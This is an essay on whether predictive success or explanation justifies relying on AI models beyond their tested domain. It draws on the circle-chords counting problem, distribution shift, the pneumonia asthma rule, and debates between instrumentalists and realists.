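# Predictive success versus explanation as grounds for relying on AI models beyond the domain where they were tested

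## What the dispute is about

People can have two grounds for relying on an AI model outside the conditions where it was tested. One is predictive success, meaning that the model got the test cases right and they expect it to get other cases right too. The other is explanation, meaning that someone knows how the model produces right answers and can work out from that whether it will do so elsewhere. Many current models have only test results to support them. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar choice in the debate between instrumentalism and realism, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the success of deep neural networks as reopening that century-old debate.

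### A rule that works five times

A counting problem shows the difference. If every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line (a chord), and no three chords meet at one place inside, the chords cut the disc into regions. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. The obvious rule, that each new point doubles the count to give 2^(n−1) regions for n points, fits these five results but fails at six points, which give 31 regions instead of 32. Ten points give 256 instead of 512. *The Moser’s formula for the division of the circle by chords problem* (Rodríguez-Lucatero, 2017) recounts that Leo Moser discussed the problem in 1949 in a section titled "On the danger of induction", where induction means guessing a general rule from instances.

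To get the true count, draw the chords one at a time, as Jobbings (2008), in *Chords and regions*, does. An empty circle has one region. Suppose a new chord crosses k of the chords already there. The crossings cut it into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, so the chord adds one region for itself and one for each crossing. When all the chords are in place,

regions = 1 + chords + crossings.

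Each pair of points gives one chord, so there are C(n,2) chords, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Each set of four points gives exactly one crossing, because there are three ways to pair off four points and in only one of them do the two chords cross inside the circle. So

regions = 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4).

| Points | Chords | Crossings | Regions | Doubling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
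| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 57 | 64 |
| 10 | 45 | 210 | 256 | 512 |

Nothing in this formula doubles, so the run of powers of two needs an account of its own. Dijkstra (1986), in *A solution designed by A. Blokhuis*, gives one using Pascal's triangle, the array in which each number is the sum of two neighbours in the row above: C(n,k) = C(n−1,k−1) + C(n−1,k). Split C(n,2) and C(n,4) in this way, write the 1 as C(n−1,0), and the formula becomes

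regions = C(n−1,0) + C(n−1,1) + C(n−1,2) + C(n−1,3) + C(n−1,4).

These are the first five numbers in a row of the triangle. The row has n numbers, which add up to 2^(n−1). Campesato (2018) concludes in *A proof of the circle problem* that the count is a power of two, as the doubling rule requires, when n is at most 5, because the first five numbers then include the whole row. For six points the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, so the sum leaves out the final 1. For ten points the row has ten numbers and is symmetric, so the first five add up to exactly half the total.

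This derivation lets us work out where the doubling rule fails, and how far off it is from then on, without counting any regions at n = 6. The five successes alone are not enough to work this out, because the five counts would have been the same if the doubling had continued forever.

The derivation also covers changes that nobody tried. If six points are evenly spaced, the three longest chords all pass through the centre. The last of these to be drawn crosses the other two at a single point, so it has one fewer piece, and the count drops from 31 to 30. Three chords that meet at one interior point need six separate endpoints, so no experiment with five or fewer points could have revealed that spacing matters. An explanation, in the sense this dispute needs, identifies what produces an outcome and lets us derive how the outcome would change under different conditions.

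The example favors explanation, though. It is famous because the pattern breaks, and many sequences that begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 do keep doubling. It shows that a perfect record can end without warning, but not how often that happens. The explanation is also a complete proof, which no one has for a large neural network.

### Instrumentalism and realism

Instrumentalists regard a theory or model as a tool and judge it by how well it predicts, whether or not it describes what is really going on. They have disagreed about how to interpret terms for things nobody can observe. In the traditional version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, such terms have no meaning by themselves, and "electron" might stand for a white streak in a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which some philosophers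 count as a form of instrumentalism, treats claims about electrons as literally true or false but holds that we need believe only what a theory implies about observable things. According to P. Kyle Stanford's *Instrumentalism*, these views share the idea that one can make full practical use of a theory without believing what it seems to claim about nature.

Realists think science can achieve more than this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general formulation, they hold that our best theories are true or approximately true descriptions of a world that does not depend on our minds, including the parts nobody can observe. Most realists allow that any particular theory may turn out badly mistaken. Realists about models think we should seek ones that describe what is really going on, and that a model's success can be evidence that it does.

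Both positions developed around theories that people wrote down, and a trained model is a different sort of object. Developers train a model by running examples with known answers through a formula with a great many adjustable values, changing the values step by step until the outputs come close to those answers. They then test the model on cases they kept out of training, whose answers are also known. The test score is the average result over those cases, such as the share the model gets right.

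This procedure doesn't require anyone to state a theory of the subject. That is why *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* remarks that a deep neural network "can appear strongly instrumentalist": it may learn to predict directly from observations, with nothing in it that corresponds to an explicit account of entities and mechanisms. According to the same work, a network that predicts accurately may have identified a real causal structure, captured a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or exploited an accidental regularity in its training data. All three can produce the same test score, but they differ in what happens when conditions change. An accidental regularity may disappear at the first change.

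Instrumentalists hold that a model's test score is enough to justify using it within the tested domain, meaning the range of conditions that the test cases actually cover. Realists can agree that the model works there, but they object that without an explanation nobody can tell where the success will end. Some scientists in the field now make the same objection. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) contends that machine learning has traditionally "divorced prediction from explanation", and that the success of ever larger predictive models has left interpretation as an afterthought. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* argues, "Understanding generalizes in ways that prediction alone cannot." Its example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, which gave neuroscientists a framework for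 other senses and inspired a family of neural networks used in computer vision. This is good evidence that an explanation can carry an idea from one field to another, but weaker evidence that an explanation would let someone foresee where a given model will fail.

### Why an opaque model is not automatically an instrumentalist's model

Williams and Drayson argue in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* that the distinction between realism and instrumentalism is independent of the distinction between mechanistic and black-box models. A black-box model relates inputs to outputs and leaves out whatever lies between them, while a mechanistic model describes the parts in between. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because a black-box model looks like an instrumentalist's model and a mechanistic model looks like a realist's.

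Williams and Drayson discuss models that treat perception or reasoning as calculating probabilities from evidence. Some of these models specify only the best response to each input, while others include the claim that the nervous system carries out the calculation. Williams and Drayson take from the philosopher Stathis Psillos the criterion that something is real if it plays an indispensable role in explaining well-founded phenomena, and they point out that an explanation need not describe a mechanism. Biologists explain the life cycles of certain cicadas by the fact that a prime number of years minimises overlap with the cycles of other creatures, without describing the insects' physiology. The derivation of the circle count involves no causes either. A black-box model can therefore explain something, and a realist can believe it. Conversely, traditional instrumentalists treat theories about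 electrons and other hidden parts as devices for calculating what they would observe.

Williams and Drayson make this case for models of the mind, not for AI models, and philosophers who have written about neural networks disagree on how it applies to them. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that such systems often contain an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. He counts this as a kind of understanding that falls short of the scientific ideal, partly because the system's symbols do not match the parts of the thing it models and it unifies only weakly. Boge (2021), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, argues that deep networks are instrumental in a sense that makes them non-explanatory. Freeborn and Boge could accept the same test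 scores and still disagree about whether a network contains something that corresponds to the world, a question that is not settled by how hard people find its workings to interpret.

### Predictions by a model and predictions about a model

The word "prediction" can mean two things that are easily confused. One is a model's output about the world, such as the structure it outputs for a given protein, which a laboratory can check against the protein. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a 2024 Nobel Prize for models that predict protein structures and that substantially outperformed all earlier methods on a long-running benchmark (Freiesleben and Zezulka 2026, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

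A prediction about a model is somebody's expectation of how the model will perform or behave. Take MNIST, a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Someone who concludes that such a method will misread roughly 13 of the next 10,000 digits is making a prediction about it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that suffice for this step from a score to the expected error on new cases:

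- the test data are independent of the model, so that nobody used them in training it;
- the test cases are independent samples from one distribution;
- there are enough of them for the average to be close to its long-run value.

The new digits must also come from the same distribution. If the next 10,000 come from a different population of writers, the test no longer supports the figure of 13.

Whether a model's outputs are accurate in new conditions is a separate question from whether we can foresee their accuracy there, and an explanation might help with either. The doubling rule wrongly predicts 32 for six points, but a person who knows the derivation can correctly predict that the rule will overshoot by one. A person who has seen only the five successes will probably expect the rule to succeed again, and be wrong. A model can also do well in new conditions when nobody had good grounds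 to expect it.

### Distributions and how they change

A distribution is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, from which data come. Cases are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training or test data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. A distribution shift is a change between the distribution on which people tested a model and the one on which they later use it. Each case consists of an input and an outcome, so the mix can change in two ways, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the usual names for them. Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, and outcome shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

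Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate familiar inputs from new ones. In their running example, a model predicts from demographic facts whether a person has a job. After training on data from West Virginia, its predictions are correct for 70% of people there but only 61% of people in Maryland. Several changes could explain the nine-point drop.

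Maryland may have the same kinds of cases as West Virginia, only in different proportions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's accuracy is 90% on one group of cases and 50% on another. If West Virginia has equal numbers of each, the model's overall accuracy there is 70%. If the easier group makes up only 27.5% of cases in Maryland, overall accuracy there is 61%, even though accuracy on each group is the same in both states.

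The link between input and outcome may have changed instead: people with the same demographic profile may be more likely to have work in one state than in the other. If the groups stay equal in size and accuracy on the easier one falls from 90% to 72%, the total is again 61%. Or Maryland may have people whose profiles were rare or absent in the West Virginia data, and the model may do badly on them. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the remedies differ. If the proportions have changed, developers can give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new population. If the link has changed, they may need fresh data with known outcomes, or new input variables. If the cases are unfamiliar, they need examples of those cases.

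To apportion a loss of performance, Cai and colleagues introduce a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the new one. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on input x when outcomes follow the old link, and R_Q(x) its average error under the new link. E_P, E_Q and E_S stand for averages over the inputs in P, Q and S. Then

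error on Q − error on P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The brackets measure, in order, the effect of harder but familiar inputs, of a changed link between inputs and outcomes, and of inputs that were rare or unseen in training. The intermediate terms cancel, so the brackets add up exactly to the total loss for any choice of S. That choice does affect how the loss is divided among the brackets, and the authors concede that the line between the two input effects is somewhat arbitrary.

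They need S because the old and new links can only be compared on inputs that occur in both places. An input that never occurred in training has no earlier outcome to compare with the new one. The circle example has the same gap. The doubling rule is always right for one to five points, in whatever proportions those cases occur, but six points lie outside that range. Spacing the six points evenly also changes the link, since the input is still six but the outcome falls from 31 to 30. Neither failure shows up in the results for one to five points.

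## Arguments over whether accurate prediction is enough for use

Economists, philosophers, statisticians and medical ethicists have defended versions of the instrumentalist claim that accurate prediction is enough to justify using a model within the domain where it was tested. Some of them also discussed where that domain ends.

### Friedman, van Fraassen and Breiman

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, answered critics who complained that economic theory misrepresents how businesses decide. He wrote that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. His best-known example is an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the balls' paths, judges every angle exactly and does the sums in an instant. The player does none of this, but the supposition works because he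 would not be an expert if he couldn't somehow reach much the same result. Friedman argues that economists can likewise predict what firms do by treating them as if they maximised expected returns, because firms that stray far from this lose resources.

Friedman bases his confidence on a record of good predictions and on an explanation of why they come out right (poor billiard players don't become experts, and firms that perform poorly don't last). The explanation also shows where the predictions may fail, because it gives no reason to expect the formulas to predict a beginner's shots or the conduct of a firm that survives on outside money.

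Friedman acknowledges that it is hard to say where a formula works. A body falling in a vacuum covers ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. The formula is very accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but very inaccurate for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner and so closer to a vacuum. Friedman concludes that users have to find the formula's limits by trying it, not by asking whether the air pressure is near zero. He calls a statement of where the formula works "an essential part of the hypothesis", which people revise as experience accumulates. He also invents a hypothesis that leaves arrange themselves as if each sought the most sunlight, and he admits that he doesn't know the circumstances in which it holds or how to define them.

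A more general theory of falling bodies lets people calculate the effect of some disturbing factors. Friedman regards it as a more accurate tool, worth using when the added accuracy justifies the extra effort. A realist would add that the theory lets people predict how a feather will fall before anyone has dropped one.

Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. These include observable events that nobody has observed, such as future ones, so accepting a theory still means believing claims that go well beyond the data. Someone who holds van Fraassen's view therefore still has to justify predictions about untested conditions.

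Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) brought the argument to data analysis by describing two cultures among statisticians. The larger one, to which he assigned 98% of the profession, assumes that a particular random process generated the data and estimates its parameters. The smaller one treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well on cases held back from the fitting. Breiman had learned the second approach as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine, which trained chemists could work out only slowly from a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments). Breiman fitted a decision tree (a sequence of yes–no questions) to 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 others, where it was right for 95% of both the chlorine and the non-chlorine compounds. The method still depended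 on chemical knowledge, because his team wrote the 1,500 candidate questions from what they had learned about the marks that chlorine leaves.

Breiman also ran a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of how the inputs related to the outcome. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about one event, and used it to criticize statisticians who read a single well-fitting model as a description of nature. The effect is also a problem for anyone who relies on test error alone, because models that depend on different inputs can agree on every test case and then disagree when one of those inputs no longer measures the same thing.

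In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the better choice when new situations are directly similar to old ones, as in real-time flood forecasting. But he noted that people often want predictions "under quite different conditions from the data", such as the course of an epidemic or the effect on American cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He wrote that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage and replied, "I agree." He also agreed with Bruce Hoadley, who worked in credit scoring and warned that conditions change after a model is tested. Breiman's remedy was to gather data in the new context and use it to build the model. This helps when the new context already exists, but there is no outcome data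 for a policy that no country has tried, such as the X-ray cut.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The instrumentalists' strongest precedent comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the ethicist London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it works. Theories about disease have often been incomplete or wrong, so a doctor who chooses treatments because they make theoretical sense may do worse than one who relies on trial results. London wants developers to show that a system is accurate at a specified task, and regulators to limit its use to that task.

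In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) objects that people who demand interpretable models rarely say clearly what they mean by "interpretable". She argues that they usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as knowing whether a decision is justified or catching discrimination, and that they can often achieve that purpose by other means, such as checking the model's reliability or examining its training data for bias.

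Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that a doctor without insight into an algorithm is still justified in believing its result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Their evidence for reliability includes checks on the software, tests of whether results survive small changes, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that transparency would settle the matter, because if a second program explains the first, users need a reason to rely on the second. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it, since a doctor must still weigh what the patient wants.

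The comparison with drugs shows that not knowing how something works need not rule out using it, but it is a weaker guide to whether a result will hold in new settings. Regulators approve modern drugs after trials that compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not, so the evidence covers what happens when doctors use it. A model's test score usually comes from old records of patients whose treatment did not depend on the model. Reorganising a hospital's wards also leaves a drug's chemistry unchanged, but it can affect a model that works from medical records, because the model depends on who orders which tests and who receives which treatments.

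### An oracle and a change of policy

In *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1997) argues against instrumentalism, the view that science is only for prediction. He imagines that visitors from another planet leave us an oracle that predicts the result of any possible experiment but explains nothing. If instrumentalism were right, we would have no further use for theories. But to build a spaceship, we would still have to design it ourselves before asking the oracle what would happen at launch. If it predicted an explosion, we would have to work out the cause and how to fix it. Deutsch remarks that the physical world is already an oracle of this sort, because it gives the result of any experiment we carry out.

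Deutsch's oracle story shows that users need something besides predictions to decide what to ask, and to know what to change when the oracle predicts that a design will fail. An instrumentalist can partly answer this by pointing out that, with a fast enough oracle, engineers could submit millions of slightly different designs and keep the ones that fly. Since the oracle is never wrong, the story is not evidence that an opaque model will fail outside its tested domain.

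Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, take the instrumentalist reply further, although they end up as realists. They call a learning algorithm's outputs "naked predictions" because they come with no claim about what exists. Realists argue that someone who understands gravity can immediately apply it in any other solar system. The instrumentalist reply is that a user needs only the right outputs for the right inputs, and an algorithm with enough data would supply those too. Hooker and Hooker find that most arguments from simplicity, risk and efficiency fail against this reply, and they rest their realism mainly on the value to us of knowing what the world is made of. They still have a practical doubt, because some complex systems change their whole pattern of behaviour at a threshold, and they suspect that algorithms may be unable to characterise such changes.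 The reply also depends on the algorithm already having data from the other solar system, which a person applying the law of gravity there does not need.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) describes a case where using a pattern destroys it. Governments used large statistical models of the economy both to forecast and to compare policies. The equations summarised how people had behaved, which depended partly on the policies then in force. Lucas argued that a new policy would change people's behaviour, so the equations would change too.

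One of his examples is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which a simplified version with invented figures makes easy to follow. Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation matches what people expect, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds expectations:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years people expect 2% inflation, and actual inflation varies a little around that figure. A forecaster who has never thought about expectations will find an accurate rule in the data, namely that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. By this rule, 6% inflation should bring unemployment down to 4%, so the government sets a 6% inflation target. People come to expect 6% inflation, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and unemployment goes back to 6%.

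Lucas allowed that such models could forecast well in the short term, but he denied that this success was evidence of their value for comparing policies. He proposed modelling how people form expectations and make decisions, so that economists could work out how behaviour would respond to a change in policy. The resulting policy advice depends on the economists' account of those decisions being correct.

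### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers in the United States compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network did best, with a 0.86 probability of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. Another method, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

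The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients matched the records, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there more than offset their added risk.

Some invented figures show how both things can be true. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 90% go to intensive care, where 4% die, and 14% of the others die. Then

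death rate with asthma = (0.9 × 4%) + (0.1 × 14%) = 5%.

A model that learns the 5% figure is correct, and new records from the same hospitals will match it. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients will look like good candidates. Those sent home lose the intensive care that produced the 5% figure, and their death rate rises towards 14%. A model that rated asthma patients as high-risk would be better for deciding admissions, but it would get a worse test score.

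Collecting more records of the same kind would not have solved this. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, uses Judea Pearl's distinction between ordinary statistical analysis, which estimates probabilities under static conditions, and causal analysis, which also estimates how those probabilities would change under an intervention such as a treatment. Causal analysis always needs an assumption that can't be tested with observational data. In the example, that assumption concerns why one in ten asthma patients did not receive intensive care. If doctors withheld intensive care only from the mildest cases, the true risk of sending the others home is greater than 14%.

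An instrumentalist can say that the model accurately predicted deaths among patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who gets that care. London's requirement that a system do only the task for which it has been validated would have forbidden this use. A realist will answer that the test score gave no sign of the problem. People noticed it because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. The researchers in the 1990s decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network had learned that nobody had spotted.

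Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a type of model that shows each input's contribution as a graph. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. The graphs again showed lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could remove or redraw a graph they knew to be misleading.

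Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should make decisions about health or liberty with models they can read. She says an explanation added to an opaque model must differ from the model in places, because otherwise it would be the model itself, and users can't tell which places. She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or the number of previous arrests. She supports this with Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data about equally well. If that happens, there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable.

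Her case is easier to accept for tables of named quantities than for images or speech, where the inputs are thousands of pixels or sound samples. Readable models also depend on what the reader knows. In the pneumonia work, the readable model learned the same misleading pattern as the others, and it took a doctor's knowledge to catch it. In a field where nobody has such knowledge, people could mistake a bad rule for a discovery.

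### Evidence that ties a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is usually the wrong thing to worry about. What matters is link uncertainty, which she defines as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three deep neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already had extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole indicates whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong.
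- Deep Patient, trained on the medical records of some 700,000 people, predicted 78 kinds of illness more accurately than competing models. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
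- The third guessed from dating-site photographs whether a person identified as gay. Shown five images of each person, it picked the right one of two people in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan considers the link very weak, because the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs.

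The least well-founded of the three conclusions had high reported accuracy, and knowing more about the networks' individual weights would not have helped rank the conclusions. This fits the pneumonia case, where the decisive fact was about hospitals, not the network. Sullivan notes that even the strong link has limits, because the melanoma network's developers trained it mainly on white skin and it is unreliable on other skin tones.

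Sullivan asks whether scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model, not whether they should rely on its predictions. Buijsman sides with her critics Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who argue that her claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon by means of a network does require understanding the network. Her proposal seems to me to do better when applied to relying on predictions, but it leaves a gap, because people need some idea of what the model is responding to before they can look for evidence about a link. Sullivan accepts this up to a point, but thinks that rough methods, such as maps of the parts of an image that most affected the output, usually give us enough information. Entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the two risks could have revealed the asthma pattern in the neural network without any examination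 of its internal workings, but this method only finds patterns that somebody thinks to check.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that test results never support a model by themselves. Infinitely many models fit any body of data, and for any further prediction, some of those models make it. Large neural networks, for example, are so flexible that some setting of their parameters will reproduce all the existing data plus an invented result for an untried case. A network's prediction for that case therefore depends on its design, and perhaps on details of its training, as well as on the data. Anyone who infers from the network's test score that the prediction is right is assuming something about its design and training, and also that future cases will resemble past ones.

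Scorzato stresses that traditional science has the same problem. Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. He sees a difference of degree. A traditional model has few assumptions, and people usually state its domain in measurable quantities, so they can withhold a prediction when a case falls outside it. In practice, nobody states such a domain for a neural network, since nobody has a list of the features it depends on. The network's reported confidence is a poor substitute, because it often rises as the inputs get further from the training data. Scorzato recommends models with simple assumptions, though he presents simplicity as a surrogate for reliability and doesn't claim to have shown that simpler assumptions are truer.

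### Who says where the domain ends

To apply the instrumentalist claim, someone must decide whether the next case lies inside the tested domain, and the test score can't settle that.

Suppose an asthma patient arrives at a hospital that has just adopted the pneumonia model. He resembles hundreds of patients in the test data on every input, such as age, blood pressure and asthma. If the domain is a range of inputs, he is well within it. But the hospital will treat him differently from those patients, and treatment after admission was never an input. Recognizing that he is outside the tested domain requires knowing that treatment affects survival and that using the model will change treatment.

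Any new case differs from the tested ones in countless ways, including the date, and most of these don't matter. Someone who says that the date doesn't matter but the admission policy does is making a claim about what produces the outcome, and so is partly explaining it. I think realists are right at least that predictive success alone can't determine the boundary of a domain.

Instrumentalists can fairly answer that experience taught us which differences matter, and that an explanation is itself a hypothesis whose limits we discover by testing, as physicists did with Newton's laws. Durán and Jongsma already count expert judgement as evidence of reliability, so they don't exclude knowledge of which differences matter. Instrumentalists can also point out that the pneumonia case required little explanation. It was enough to know that the network's output fell when a patient had asthma, and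 why asthma patients had been surviving, without knowing how the network computed that output.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of this knowledge people need before they use a model, and whether further testing can make up for what they lack. They need very little when someone can check each output before anyone acts on it. Scorzato gives the example of drug discovery, where a model only proposes candidates and laboratory tests determine which ones work. A hospital can't check a model's advice to send a patient home in this way, because it finds out whether the decision was safe only after the patient has left.

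### Trials, new sites and monitoring

A prospective trial is the instrumentalists' best reply. Researchers would let the model guide admissions for some patients, chosen at random, leave the others to usual care and count the deaths in each group. This tests the use of the model, so it avoids the error in the asthma case, and nobody has to understand the model to run the trial. The average result can still hide a harm. If asthma patients make up 5% of the total, the invented figures above give an overall death rate under usual care of (0.95 × 11%) + (0.05 × 5%) = 10.7%. If the model lowers the rate for everyone else to 10% but raises it for asthma patients to 14%, the overall rate is 10.2%. The trial would count as a success, although almost three times as many asthma patients die. Researchers would find this if they compared patients with and without asthma, and they would choose that comparison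 because they had some reason to suspect asthma. A trial's result also applies to the hospitals and years in which it took place, so another hospital that wants to rely on the model faces the question of whether the result holds there.

Validation at each new site deals with some of that. By running the model on its own past records before adopting it, a hospital can discover that its patients or record-keeping differ from those in the original test. The later history of a sepsis alarm shows that hospitals have good reason to do this. But validation would not have caught the asthma problem. If the second hospital had also been sending asthma patients to intensive care, its records would show few deaths among them, and the model would pass. Every site that followed the same treatment policy would add another apparent success.

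Monitoring after adoption can catch a change that nobody foresaw, but only after some of the harm has happened. Suppose a hospital sees 500 pneumonia patients a year, 25 of them with asthma. On the same invented figures, deaths among those 25 would rise from about one a year to three or four. Staff might notice within a year or two if they counted asthma patients separately, but if they watched only the total, they would see deaths fall.

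Monitoring is also difficult because doctors act on the model's predictions. If the model rates a patient as high-risk and doctors respond with intensive treatment, the patient may well survive, and the prediction will look like a mistake in the records. If the hospital retrains the model on such records, the model will learn to rate similar patients as low-risk, which is how the original model came to rate asthma patients that way.

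## Does success show that a model represents the world correctly?

Trials and monitoring check a model's outputs, but many realists infer from a long run of correct outputs that something inside the model matches the part of the world it deals with. If they are right, success gives some reason to trust the model in untested conditions, because it should keep working wherever that part of the world stays the same.

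### The no-miracles argument and the base rate

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of this reasoning, called the no-miracles argument, in 1975, when he wrote that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". We should expect a theory that is at least approximately true to make correct predictions, but a badly wrong theory could do so only by coincidence, which becomes hard to believe after many correct predictions.

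Bas van Fraassen answered that scientists throw out theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving theories succeed. Jarrett Leplin replied with a comparison to Wimbledon. Having to win the earlier matches explains why the finalists are great players, but it doesn't explain what makes these particular players great.

Another objection is that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy, as Howson first argued in 2000 and again in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (2013). Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, illustrates the fallacy with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a person with a positive result has only about a 2% chance of being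 ill. Predictive success is like the positive result: even if nearly all true theories succeed and few false ones do, most successful theories may be false if true theories are rare to begin with. The no-miracles argument leaves out how common true theories are, which is what realists and their opponents disagree about.

Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, find the same gap in the main argument against realism, the pessimistic induction. This argument concludes that today's successful theories will prove false because many earlier successful theories did. They think the gap explains why the two sides have talked past each other.

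Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, whose reply Nyström defends, proposed a way to estimate the missing number. They start from the share of theories in a field that succeed when scientists test them, which people can in principle count. Call that share r. Let a be the share of theories that are approximately true, h the chance that such a theory succeeds, and l the chance that any other theory does. Then

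r = h × a + l × (1 − a), and so a = (r − l) / (h − l).

An anti-realist who accepts the values of h, l and r can no longer assume that true theories are as rare as he likes.

Magnus and Callender thought it impossible to count, or even fairly sample, all the theories that scientists have considered. Florian Boge raised another doubt by imagining weather forecasters in ancient Greece, several of them fairly successful. He asked whether we should expect a new forecaster to succeed merely because she too talks about the weather. Nyström argues that Boge's challenges do not make the argument logically invalid, and Dawid and Hartmann point out that a sceptic can wait while scientists test more theories. But Boge's question still matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a new model, because the record of other models is a guide to the new one only if it resembles them in how it works and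 what it is for.

### The argument applied to AI models

In 2024 the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extended the frequency version to AI. A trained network contains no sentences, so nothing in it is straightforwardly true or false. They therefore replaced approximate truth with accuracy, which comes in degrees and applies to things like maps. Some philosophers hold that nothing can represent anything unless somebody intends it to. The three replied that, on the leading theories of mind, the internal states of both brains and networks can represent things without anyone intending them to.

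The remaining obstacle was that nobody can identify a theory inside a network to credit for its success. They answered that successes in ordinary science can't be credited to single theories either. To locate Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier combined Newton's laws with observations, approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of planets that fits some of them but is far from true. So their conclusion concerns the accuracy of everything that contributes to the output, taken as a whole. This settles little about new conditions, because a calculation can succeed with a false part in it, as Le Verrier's did, and that part may matter more when conditions change.

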